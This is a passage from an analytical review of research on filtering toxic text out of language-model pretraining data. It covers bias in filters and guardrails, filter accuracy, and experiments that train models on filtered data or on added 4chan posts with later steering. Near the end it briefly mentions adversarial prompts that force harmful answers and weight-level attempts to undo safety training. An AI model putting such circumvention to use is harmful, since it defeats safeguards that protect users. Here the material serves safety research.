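| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
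| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, but in their figures the Shutterstock list is the only filter that clearly does so. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones and treated men and women alike. The Dolma classifier's flagging rates differed by less than three points in both comparisons, although it flagged 50.9% of mentions of people questioning their gender. HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The guardrails aren't consistent across groups either, since Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged non-binary mentions slightly less often than mentions of men.

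According to the paper, the percentages come from 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The 76.8% is therefore the share of those sentences about transgender people that Shutterstock's list flagged, not the chance that it flags any web sentence about a transgender person. For example, the list might flag 300 of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. If the other filters flag another 100 sentences about the first group and 300 about the second, the list's rate among flagged sentences is 75% for the first group and 50% for the second, even though it flagged both groups at the same rate overall.

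This selection affects the guardrails' figures too. About three quarters of the sentences in the transgender group contained a word from the sexual-vocabulary list, compared with half in the cisgender group. A hypothetical guardrail that ignored identity and flagged 70% of sentences with a listed word and 25% of the rest would flag 60% of the transgender group and 47% of the cisgender group. Qwen3Guard's gap was wider than that, but part of it could come from sexual subject matter rather than the identity mention.

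The data are also inconsistent. If each sentence had a flag from at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates would add up to at least 100% in every group. The rates total 101% for transgender mentions but only 77% for cisgender mentions, so the cisgender group seems to include many sentences that no filter flagged. Guardrails seldom flag such sentences, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

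The regional results need similar caution. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central America, 26.2% of those mentioning other regions and 6.5% of those mentioning Western Europe. Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences. Rates this close to 100% suggest that the sentences came from an unusual set of pages, perhaps repeated adult advertising, but Stranisci and colleagues don't report checking for this.

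A better test would use pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name. Without one, the size of the guardrails' bias is uncertain. But neither the audit nor the results for commercial services in *Lost in Moderation* suggest that screening outputs avoids the bias found in data filters. A developer who uses both a filter and a guardrail may remove text about the same groups from both the training data and the model's outputs.

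### What two annotators would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students interning on the project to read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. Taken at face value, these figures mean about nine in ten flags were mistakes.

The sample is not a safe guide to how often filters flag sentences that people would keep, because the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 sentences. The guardrails also flag 600 of them, and people would keep half of those. The guardrails pass the other 400, and people would keep 95% of those. Overall, people would keep 68% of the flagged sentences. But in a sample with 100 of the sentences that both flagged and 400 that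 only the filter flagged, they would keep 86%.

The students' agreement raises another doubt. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. These figures imply a chance agreement of (0.85 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or 72%, as expected if each student wanted to remove about 17% of the sentences. They would then have agreed on removing about 9%. The paper doesn't explain how it combined their answers. If a sentence counted as removed only when both students chose removal, they kept about 91% of the whole sample, flagged and unflagged. In that case, the flags barely predicted which sentences the students would remove.

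The researchers asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, not just to judge its toxicity, and the answers depended on values that people don't all share. One advertisement for webcam performers got a vote for removal because it objectified sex workers, while a similar advertisement for escorts got a vote to keep it because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. An annotator also wanted to keep a partisan complaint about asylum seekers and voter registration so that the data would include that political view, but all three guardrails flagged it.

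Other flags were clearer errors. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart. The students' most common reason for keeping text was that it contained practical information of this kind, which they cited for 76 sentences.

A check on a different classifier also found many false alarms. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scored documents from Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 model, on a scale up to 5 and counted the 4.7% that scored 3 or more as harmful. When the researchers had a sample annotated again, 85% of the documents that had scored 3 received a lower score and no longer counted as harmful. Scores also fell for 98% of the documents that had scored 4, though some of these may have dropped only to 3 and still counted as harmful. Deleting every document that scored 3 or more would therefore have removed a lot of text that the second annotation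 cleared.

### Attempts at better filters

Many false alarms involve text that discusses something harmful without promoting it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) introduces HarmFormer, a filter built to distinguish such text from text that promotes harm. For each of five kinds of harm, it labels a web page safe, topical or toxic. For instance, a clinical guide to eating disorders is topical, and a page that encourages people to starve themselves is toxic. A developer can then delete the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

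Mendu and colleagues estimated that 2.1% of C4's pages were toxic and 6.8% were topical, meaning they covered a harmful subject without being toxic. For hate and violence, the shares were 0.3% and 2.8%, so a filter that removed every page on the subject would delete about nine topical pages for each toxic one.

HarmFormer was trained on labels from GPT-4o, which followed detailed instructions for identifying toxic pages. These instructions were first tested on 491 pages labelled by two experts, where GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for Perspective. HarmFormer is much smaller than GPT-4o and needs little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. It reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page.

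| Type of harm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm, such as disinformation | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Toxic in any category | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

HarmFormer does well on sexual content but misses more than half of the pages that promote hate or violence, and 41% of the pages it flags for hate or violence are false alarms. Most of its false alarms are pages that report hateful remarks or violent events without endorsing them, which is the kind of text the topical label is meant to protect.

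These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, because it also labelled the test pages. On a separate public set of 1,680 short texts released by OpenAI, HarmFormer's F1 score was 0.73, against 0.66 for Perspective and 0.66 to 0.70 for Llama Guard 3. It caught more toxic texts than Perspective, with a recall of 0.84 against 0.55, but its precision was lower, at 0.64 against 0.82. HarmFormer could therefore be the worse choice for a developer worried about losing harmless text. Mendu and colleagues left training a model on the filtered data to future work.

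A classifier designed for web text worked badly on old books and newspapers. It gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or with ordinary words such as "army" and "fear". Arnett and colleagues built an open classifier, Celadon, for these older texts. It scores each text from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias based on race or origin, gender, religion and disability. Llama 3.1 labelled the training data, following instructions that the researchers had refined against just 15 passages annotated by people.

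Celadon's plain accuracy for disability bias was 98.5%, but a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well, because 97.9% of the training texts scored 0 in this category. Weighted accuracy is more useful because it allows for the uneven distribution of scores. It ranged from 69.7% for disability bias to 74.5% for violence, again measured against Llama's labels.

Because the Celadon classifier makes mistakes and old text is scarce, Arnett and colleagues leave texts with low total scores unchanged, add a content warning to those in the middle range and have Llama rewrite the worst instead of deleting them. Llama reassesses each text before changing it, so it can correct some of Celadon's false alarms.

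Neither evaluation reports error rates for African American English or any other dialect, so it is unknown whether these filters would remove less of it. Stranisci and Hardmeier name the makers of Dolma, who tested their toxicity filter on several varieties of English, as a rare exception. But the Dolma classifier still disfavoured African American English in Deas and colleagues' audit.

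## Toxicity filters and quality filters compared in 1.5-billion-parameter models

A filter's error rate doesn't show how a model trained on the remaining text will behave. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Shayne Longpre, Gregory Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. The Pile is an 825-gigabyte collection from 22 sources, including web pages, books, research papers and code. Some versions differed in age or sources, and others had gone through a toxicity or quality filter.

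### The filters and the tests

The toxicity filter removed every document with a Perspective score above a threshold. Longpre and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

The quality filter used a classifier that Google had built for its earlier language models GLaM and PaLM. The classifier was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites from other text, using the words in a document but not their order. Its scores run from 0 for high quality to 1 for low quality, and the researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold of 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7. "Quality" here means resemblance to the selected sources, so a false or badly argued page can be rated high quality.

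The researchers also ran both filters in reverse. The inverse toxicity filter removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06, and the inverse quality filter removed the documents with the best quality scores.

Their copy of C4 still contained the pages with banned words. This partly explains why the 0.5 threshold removed 24% of it, although only 0.6% of the documents in DeepMind's copy scored that high. Their percentages also seem to measure text, not documents, since filtering with the word list kept 79% of their copy, the same share of text that Dodge and colleagues found. Toxic documents in C4 are about 2.5 times as long as average, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents. The gap is still large enough that the two teams may have scored long documents differently.

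The models took three kinds of test:

- **Toxic generation:** the researchers used RealToxicityPrompts and a second set of prompts that mentioned gender, race or religion.
- **Toxicity identification:** the researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested it on offensive stereotypes (Social Bias Frames), subtle attacks on minority groups (Toxigen) and two rounds of hate speech designed to be hard to detect (DynaHate). The score, called AUC, is the probability that the model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one.
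- **Question answering:** after fine-tuning on one dataset, Natural Questions, each model answered questions from about 30 datasets on subjects ranging from films to biomedicine.

### What toxicity filtering did

The table gives the results for C4. The changes in question answering and identification are percentages of the unfiltered model's score.

| Training data | Text kept | Question answering | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity identification |
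|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Toxicity filter at 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.7% |
| Toxicity filter at 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | 0.81 | 0.40 | −0.9% |
| Toxicity filter at 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | 0.71 | 0.35 | −1.6% |
| Toxicity filter at 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | 0.65 | 0.30 | −1.8% |
| Toxicity filter at 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | 0.55 | 0.20 | −5.2% |
| Word list | 79% | not reported | 0.75 | 0.32 | −1.8% |
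| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.7% | 0.88 | 0.50 | +1.4% |

Stricter filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. The trade-off was mild down to a threshold of 0.5 and much steeper at 0.3. Most of the drop in recognition at 0.3 came from DynaHate, where AUC on the final round fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. This means the model ranked a harmless text above a hateful one in 24.4% of pairs instead of 15.8%. On Toxigen, AUC fell by less than one point.

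This result matters for moderation because people who try to evade a filter write text like DynaHate's. A company that adapts a heavily filtered model to screen comments would start with a weaker model. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers pretrain models to recognise toxicity well, then reduce toxic output through fine-tuning or steering. That advice depends on how well fine-tuning and steering work. A developer could also train a separate moderation model on unfiltered text, but this would require a second pretraining run.

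Filtering the Pile had weaker effects in the same direction. A threshold of 0.3 again removed about 40% of the text, but the toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell only from 0.89 to 0.79. Identification fell by 2.7%.

The researchers trained one model per condition, so small differences may be due to chance. Their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 show AUCs of 91.2% and 93.1% on Social Bias Frames. The steady trend across thresholds is better evidence than any single result.

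### Removing the least toxic text

The model trained on data from the inverse toxicity filter identified toxicity better than the models trained with any of the ordinary toxicity filters on all four tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend this filter to developers who mainly want a model that recognises toxicity.

Removing the least toxic 8% of the text raises the share of the corpus that scores above 0.5 for toxicity only from about 24% to 26%. Yet toxicity identification improved by 1.4%, a surprisingly large gain for such a small change, and the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.50. On Social Bias Frames, the gain is 2.0 points against one set of results for unfiltered C4 and 0.1 against the other. The gains on DynaHate are more convincing because they are at least one point against either set.

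The strictest quality filter did just as well as the inverse toxicity filter, with an average AUC of 90.3% over the four tests, compared with 90.1%. A developer could therefore get the same improvement in identifying toxicity without deliberately removing harmless text.

### What quality filtering did

| Training data | Text kept | Question answering | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity identification |
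|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 0 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Quality filter at 0.975 | 91% | +2.5% | 0.85 | 0.46 | −0.1% |
| Quality filter at 0.95 | 84% | +1.0% | 0.86 | 0.44 | +1.1% |
| Quality filter at 0.9 | 73% | +1.2% | 0.85 | 0.45 | +1.2% |
| Quality filter at 0.7 | 46% | +0.7% | 0.87 | 0.45 | +1.8% |
| Highest-quality text removed | 73% | −3.1% | 0.86 | 0.44 | −0.9% |

Quality filtering improved question answering on average, even when it removed more than half of the text. The mildest filter raised scores by about 6% on academic and biomedical questions. Toxicity identification also improved, except with the mildest filter, although one caption in the paper states that identification declined.

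Longpre and colleagues reported that every quality filter increased toxic generation, by 7% to 11% averaged over the two kinds of RealToxicityPrompts and the prompts about gender, race and religion. The size of the increase depends on which of two sets of results is used for the unfiltered model. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.4% of that model's continuations were toxic in one set and 3.9% in the other. Using the higher figures reduces the overall increase to between 3% and 6%. A small rise is likely, since all the quality-filtered models had higher toxicity probabilities than the unfiltered model on both kinds of RealToxicityPrompts.

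### Why books score as both high-quality and toxic

In both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than the rest. Books were the clearest example, with more profanity and sexual content than any other source in the Pile and among the highest quality scores.

The two classifiers respond to different features. Novels contain strong language and erotic scenes, which raise their Perspective toxicity score. They also tend to score well on quality, because their sentences are carefully edited and the quality classifier was trained on books.

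In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) classified pages from more than 90 editions of Common Crawl by subject. Pages on sensitive subjects such as war and protests had the third-highest share of high-quality text, and most of them were news articles. A toxicity classifier often flagged these pages, so a toxicity filter can remove some of a corpus's high-quality text.

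When Longpre and colleagues left books out of the Pile, toxic generation fell by 6%, toxicity identification by 1.3% and question answering by 2.7%, although books made up only 7% of the data. Leaving out Wikipedia raised toxic generation by 4%. A quality filter that selects text resembling books might therefore make a model more toxic, while one that selects text resembling Wikipedia might make it less toxic. This can't fully explain the C4 results, because removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic generation.

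### Why a filter trained on books can hurt performance on books

Quality filtering lowered scores on questions about books, by 2.2% with the mildest filter and 6.7% with the strictest. Longpre and colleagues found this puzzling, since the classifier favours text that resembles books. Their tests include only one dataset about books, NarrativeQA, so the result may be specific to that dataset.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer a possible explanation. They studied quality filters that rank a document by how much more probable it is in the trusted texts than in ordinary web text. If an ideal classifier learned from equal numbers of both, its score would be

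s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

where p_trusted(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of document x in the two collections. Here a higher score means higher quality, unlike in the PaLM classifier.

Suppose an encyclopaedia-style page has a probability of 2 in a billion in the trusted texts and 0.5 in a billion on the web. Its score is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 0.8. A chatty short story with a probability of 4 in a billion in both collections scores 0.5. The story is twice as probable as the page in the trusted texts, but the filter ranks it lower because it is just as probable on the web.

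Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections of data. Accuracy on a science test generally improved as the selection became stricter, but loss on the trusted texts often got worse. Strict selection may also worsen performance on fiction written in everyday language, which would fit the NarrativeQA result, but nobody has tested this on Longpre and colleagues' models.

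Many newer filters select educational text, but their scores still depend partly on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a language model to reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with three widely used classifiers, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and 5% to 7% of the pages passed a common threshold only after rewording. An educational filter would probably favour novels less than the PaLM classifier did, so it might not raise toxic generation, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trained no models that could test this.

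### How much of the loss is due to a smaller dataset

Toxicity filtering also leaves less text to train on, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the fall in question answering. All their models trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens, so the filtered models had less varied text. C4 without the word-list filter has roughly 198 billion tokens, so the unfiltered model went through most of the text once. The model with the 0.3 toxicity filter went through its smaller corpus about one and a half times, and the one with the strictest quality filter about twice.

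The kind of text a filter removed mattered more than the amount. When the filters removed about a quarter of C4, question answering fell by 2.0% with the toxicity filter, rose by 1.2% with the quality filter and fell by 3.1% with the inverse quality filter. Toxicity identification fell by 1.8%, rose by 1.2% and fell by 0.9%, respectively. The strictest quality filter left less text than any toxicity filter, but the model trained on that text did better than the unfiltered model on both measures.

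The Pile results support this. Removing code and mathematics, which made up 19% of the data, changed question answering by −0.1% and identification by +0.2%. Removing books, which made up about a third as much text, did far more damage.

These comparisons don't rule out an effect of dataset size. A quality filter removes advertisements and repetitive text, and the benefit of removing them could offset a loss from having less data. Tightening the quality filter so that it kept 46% of the text instead of 73% reduced the gain in question answering from 1.2% to 0.7%. If the additional text it removed was of average value, losing more than a quarter of C4 lowered performance by only half a percentage point. If that text was worse than average, the effect of a smaller dataset would be larger. Size therefore probably accounts for a minor part of the 2.7% loss at the 0.3 threshold, but only training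 a model on a random 61% of C4 could confirm this.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) did control for the amount of training data in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, which used very small models. Their corpus had 100 million words, including speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. They removed toxic sentences from one copy and an equal number of non-toxic sentences from another. Performance fell by a similar amount, but removing non-toxic sentences did not reduce social bias as much. In that experiment, performance fell because there was less text, and bias fell because toxic text was removed. C4 is more than a thousand times larger, so it can lose the same share of its text with less harm to performance.

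Another solution is to keep the training set the same size. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) does this with its baseline word-list and classifier filters, replacing each removed example with clean text. This shows the effect of swapping toxic text for other text, which is closer to the choice facing a developer with plenty of web pages.

### Whether the word list did any better

Longpre and colleagues also filtered both corpora with Shutterstock's word list. On C4, the list removed 21% of the text and gave about the same results as Perspective at 0.7, which removed 14%. Perspective at 0.5 removed slightly more text than the list, but lowered the toxicity probability on toxic prompts to 0.65, compared with 0.75 for the list. Identification fell by 1.8% with both filters.

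The list did better on the Pile, where it kept 71% of the text and lowered the toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 0.89 to 0.76, a larger reduction than at any Perspective threshold. For the same amount of deleted text, the classifier prevented more toxic output than the list on C4, but not consistently on the Pile. The results don't include question answering for the list, so its effect on general ability is unknown.

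### What fine-tuning hides

The identification and question-answering tests measured the models after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for identification ran for 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 1.28 million examples counting repeats. This could have made up for seeing little abuse in pretraining, so the gap before fine-tuning may have been larger than the 5.2% loss measured afterwards at the 0.3 threshold.

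Many people now give models written instructions instead of training them on examples of the task. For example, a moderator might paste in a policy and ask whether a comment breaks it. Longpre and colleagues suspect that their results would also hold for this use, but did not test this.

The researchers measured toxic generation before any fine-tuning. Companies usually train a model further before releasing it, and this can reduce toxic output by itself. The fall from 0.85 to 0.55 on toxic prompts may therefore overstate the benefit that users would notice.

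### Larger models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison on larger models. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) builds on the findings about identification and question answering, but its models are smaller, at about 1 billion parameters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that models trained on unfiltered data overtake those trained on filtered data as model size increases.

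Parmar and colleagues used 2-billion-parameter models and selected for quality and low toxicity together, which Longpre and colleagues had not done, by choosing web pages that resembled a sample with both properties. Average accuracy on general benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 54.9% without this selection and 55.4% when they selected for resemblance to Wikipedia and books. The differences are small, but they suggest that a developer can favour less toxic text without losing accuracy if the selection also favours quality. Parmar and colleagues did not measure how often the models generated toxic text or how well they identified it.

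The most relevant evidence on model size comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), in which models were trained on data with individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, removed. The smaller filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at recognising medical text, but the gap closed as the models grew. According to the paper, toxicity is harder for filtered models to recognise. A model trained without medical terms can recognise medical text by its unfamiliar words, whereas toxic text is largely made of words that also appear in harmless sentences. Larger models might therefore close less of the gap for toxicity than for medicine.

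## Adding 4chan posts to the training data

Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic text recognised toxicity better but also wrote more of it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues tested whether they could remove the toxic output after training without losing the improved recognition. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with almost no rules, to the training data and then tried to suppress toxicity in the finished models.

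Li and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. The idea came partly from Lee and colleagues' finding that preference training bypasses the weights behind toxic output without removing them. Li and colleagues reason that if later training can't erase a model's representation of toxicity, a developer might do better to strengthen it.

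### How features share directions

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which give the token a position in a space with one dimension per number. A feature, such as toxicity or formality, often corresponds to a direction in this space. Models have many more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Researchers call this superposition.

Superposition makes it hard to change one feature alone because the directions for different features overlap. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures this overlap, from 0 at right angles to 1 when they coincide. If the toxicity direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, moving the model's activations 10 units away from toxicity would also move them 8 units away from informal speech.

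Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature:

E(i) = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The absolute value matters because opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, are as hard to change separately as identical ones.

A formula called the Welch bound limits how low entanglement can go. With N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least

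√( (N − M) / ((N − 1) · M) )

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8 / 44), or 0.43. Li and colleagues treat 0.43 as the minimum for the average feature, although their formula strictly applies to the most entangled one. These features can't reach even 0.43, because that would require 12 lines that all cross at the same angle, and four-dimensional space can hold only six.

The researchers tested the idea on a tiny model. Its training data came from three artificial sources that used the same four symbols but arranged them by different rules, which gave 12 features, one for each symbol in each source. They varied how much data one source contributed and trained the model 10 times on each mixture. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the other sources' features. As it became more common, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

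The toy experiment supports the claim that rare features are harder to isolate, but it doesn't show that a feature keeps getting easier to isolate once it is as common as the others.

### The models and the posts

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 and a varying number of 4chan posts. The posts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, and the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds for each share. They included 25% only to be sure of finding the best share, and don't recommend using that much.

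Fortune (2022) describes a chatbot that Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning expert, trained on 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The magazine calls the board a hub for conspiracy theories, racism and sexism. When Kilcher let the chatbot post there, it repeated the board's toxic language, and many users thought it was a person.

The 4chan posts did little damage to the models' general ability. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 52% without them and 51% when they made up either 10% or 25% of the training data. The models also became steadily better at identifying the subtle attacks on minority groups in Toxigen.

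### Whether the models represented toxicity better

The researchers trained probes to distinguish toxic from harmless Toxigen statements. Each probe used the output of one of the models' attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olmo-1B has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers.

The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the one trained only on C4, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This gain is small, but the number of heads with highly accurate probes also rose, and steering uses those heads.

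The probes provide only indirect support for the hypothesis, because Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B. A probe can accurately separate toxic from harmless statements even if its direction overlaps with another feature's.

Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. Both lists contain identity terms, including "Gay" for the C4 model and "Jew" and "Jews" for the 4chan model. Steering away from toxicity might therefore make either model less likely to mention these groups, as other detoxification methods did in Xu and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues did not check for this.

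### Steering the models away from toxicity

Their main method for suppressing toxicity was inference-time intervention, which changes a model's internal state while it writes:

1. Probes identify the 30 attention heads that best distinguish toxic from harmless text.
2. For each of these heads, the researchers find the direction that corresponds to toxicity.
3. As the model writes, a program shifts the output of each head away from toxicity along this direction. The researchers used three strengths: 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

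According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), little theory exists to guide the choice of steering strength, so developers have to find a suitable value by testing.

Li and colleagues used 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. Without steering, toxicity rose as the 4chan share increased from 0% to 20%. With steering, at all three strengths, it fell until the share reached 10% and then rose again, but stayed below the steered C4 model's. The table compares the best share, 10%, with C4 alone. Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

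| Training data and method | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, no intervention | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no intervention | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompting | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
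| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

At each steering strength, the 4chan model was less toxic than the C4 model. But medium steering raised its loss by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the C4 model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61, compared with 0.28. If toxicity were easier to suppress without side effects in the 4chan model, one would expect its loss to rise less than the C4 model's. However, the same nominal strength may not change both models equally.

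Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. With weak steering, the losses are almost equal and the 4chan model is less toxic on both tests. With medium steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The probes were trained on Toxigen statements, which may be why steering worked better on that test.

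The 4chan model's lowest scores, 2.63 and 7.11, came with an 84% rise in perplexity. Few developers would accept that for a general-purpose model.

The prompting results are some of the best evidence for the hypothesis. The researchers started each prompt with an instruction to write respectful, unbiased text. This lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.08 to 24.84 without raising its loss, but hardly changed the C4 model's score.

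The researchers also attacked the models with prompts designed to force harmful answers. Both models were highly vulnerable without steering. Strong steering helped both, and with it the 4chan model resisted the attacks somewhat better than the other model.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Li and colleagues also tried two common post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and DPO, a preference training method.

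| 4chan share | Fine-tuning, Toxigen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, Toxigen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

Adding 4chan posts lowered toxicity by only about two points with fine-tuning. With DPO, a 10% share of 4chan posts cut the RealToxicityPrompts score by more than half and raised the loss by just 0.02. The resulting model was slightly less toxic on this test than the same model with medium steering, and had a much lower loss.

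The DPO results are therefore better evidence for adding toxic text than the steering results are, at least on RealToxicityPrompts. They are less useful for comparing steering with DPO, because the DPO preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of better and worse chatbot answers, while the steering method used examples labelled for toxicity. A developer who chose pairs that contrast toxic and non-toxic text, as Lee and colleagues did, might gain less from adding 4chan posts.

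### Whether the experiment settles the question of filtering

Li and colleagues say that they give "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text from pretraining data. Their experiment is too narrow for that, mainly because it didn't compare filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus. C4 had already been filtered with a word list, and every other mixture was C4 plus 4chan posts. Adding those posts doesn't restore the harmless text that a toxicity filter removes, so the experiment can't show what a developer would gain by keeping that text.

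4chan is also an extreme source, and its posts differ from C4 in style as well as toxicity, since they are short, informal and argumentative. The researchers did not train a model on C4 plus the same amount of polite forum conversation, so some of the benefit could come from the style of the posts. The smallest share they tested was 5%, so it is unclear whether a much smaller amount would be enough.

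Large models may learn to represent toxicity well even from filtered data, if learning depends on the number of toxic examples and not their share. At a 10% share, the training data in the experiment included roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain 10 billion toxic tokens even if a filter had reduced their share to 0.1%. The experiment can't show whether the number or the share matters, because both rose together.

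Steering may also work differently in other models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and found that steering could change refusals more reliably in some architectures than in others. Better steering methods could also reduce the need for toxic training text. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reports relative reductions in toxicity of up to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B without losing general language ability.

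Perspective produced all the toxicity scores for Olmo-1B's output. It sometimes flags harmless text as toxic, so small differences between the lowest scores are hard to interpret. Human ratings would have helped with this and also shown whether the steered text was still worth reading.

In their conclusion, Li and colleagues make the more modest claim that developers should test the effect of removing bad data rather than assume it improves models. The results support this well.

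### If nobody applies the later step

A model trained with 4chan posts is safer only if someone suppresses its toxicity afterwards. Without any intervention, adding 10% 4chan posts raised the toxicity score by 20% on Toxigen and 48% on RealToxicityPrompts. Anyone who downloaded the base model and ran it without steering would get more toxic text than from the model trained only on C4.

The table allows a rough estimate of how common steering would have to be for the 4chan model to be less toxic on average than the C4 model. Suppose that a fraction q of all use includes weak steering, and that q is the same for both models. The average RealToxicityPrompts score would be 20.09q + 46.08(1 − q) for the 4chan model and 24.83q + 31.15(1 − q) for the C4 model. The 4chan model has the lower average only if q is above 76%. On Toxigen, q only has to be above 29%.

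DPO reduces this problem because the developer can apply it before releasing the model and keep the base model private. Someone with the weights could still try to undo the training, as Lee and colleagues did with GPT-2. For this reason, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* takes the opposite position from Li and colleagues, arguing that filtering is safer while post-training safeguards are unreliable. However, it is concerned with dangerous knowledge, where a failed safeguard could do much more harm.

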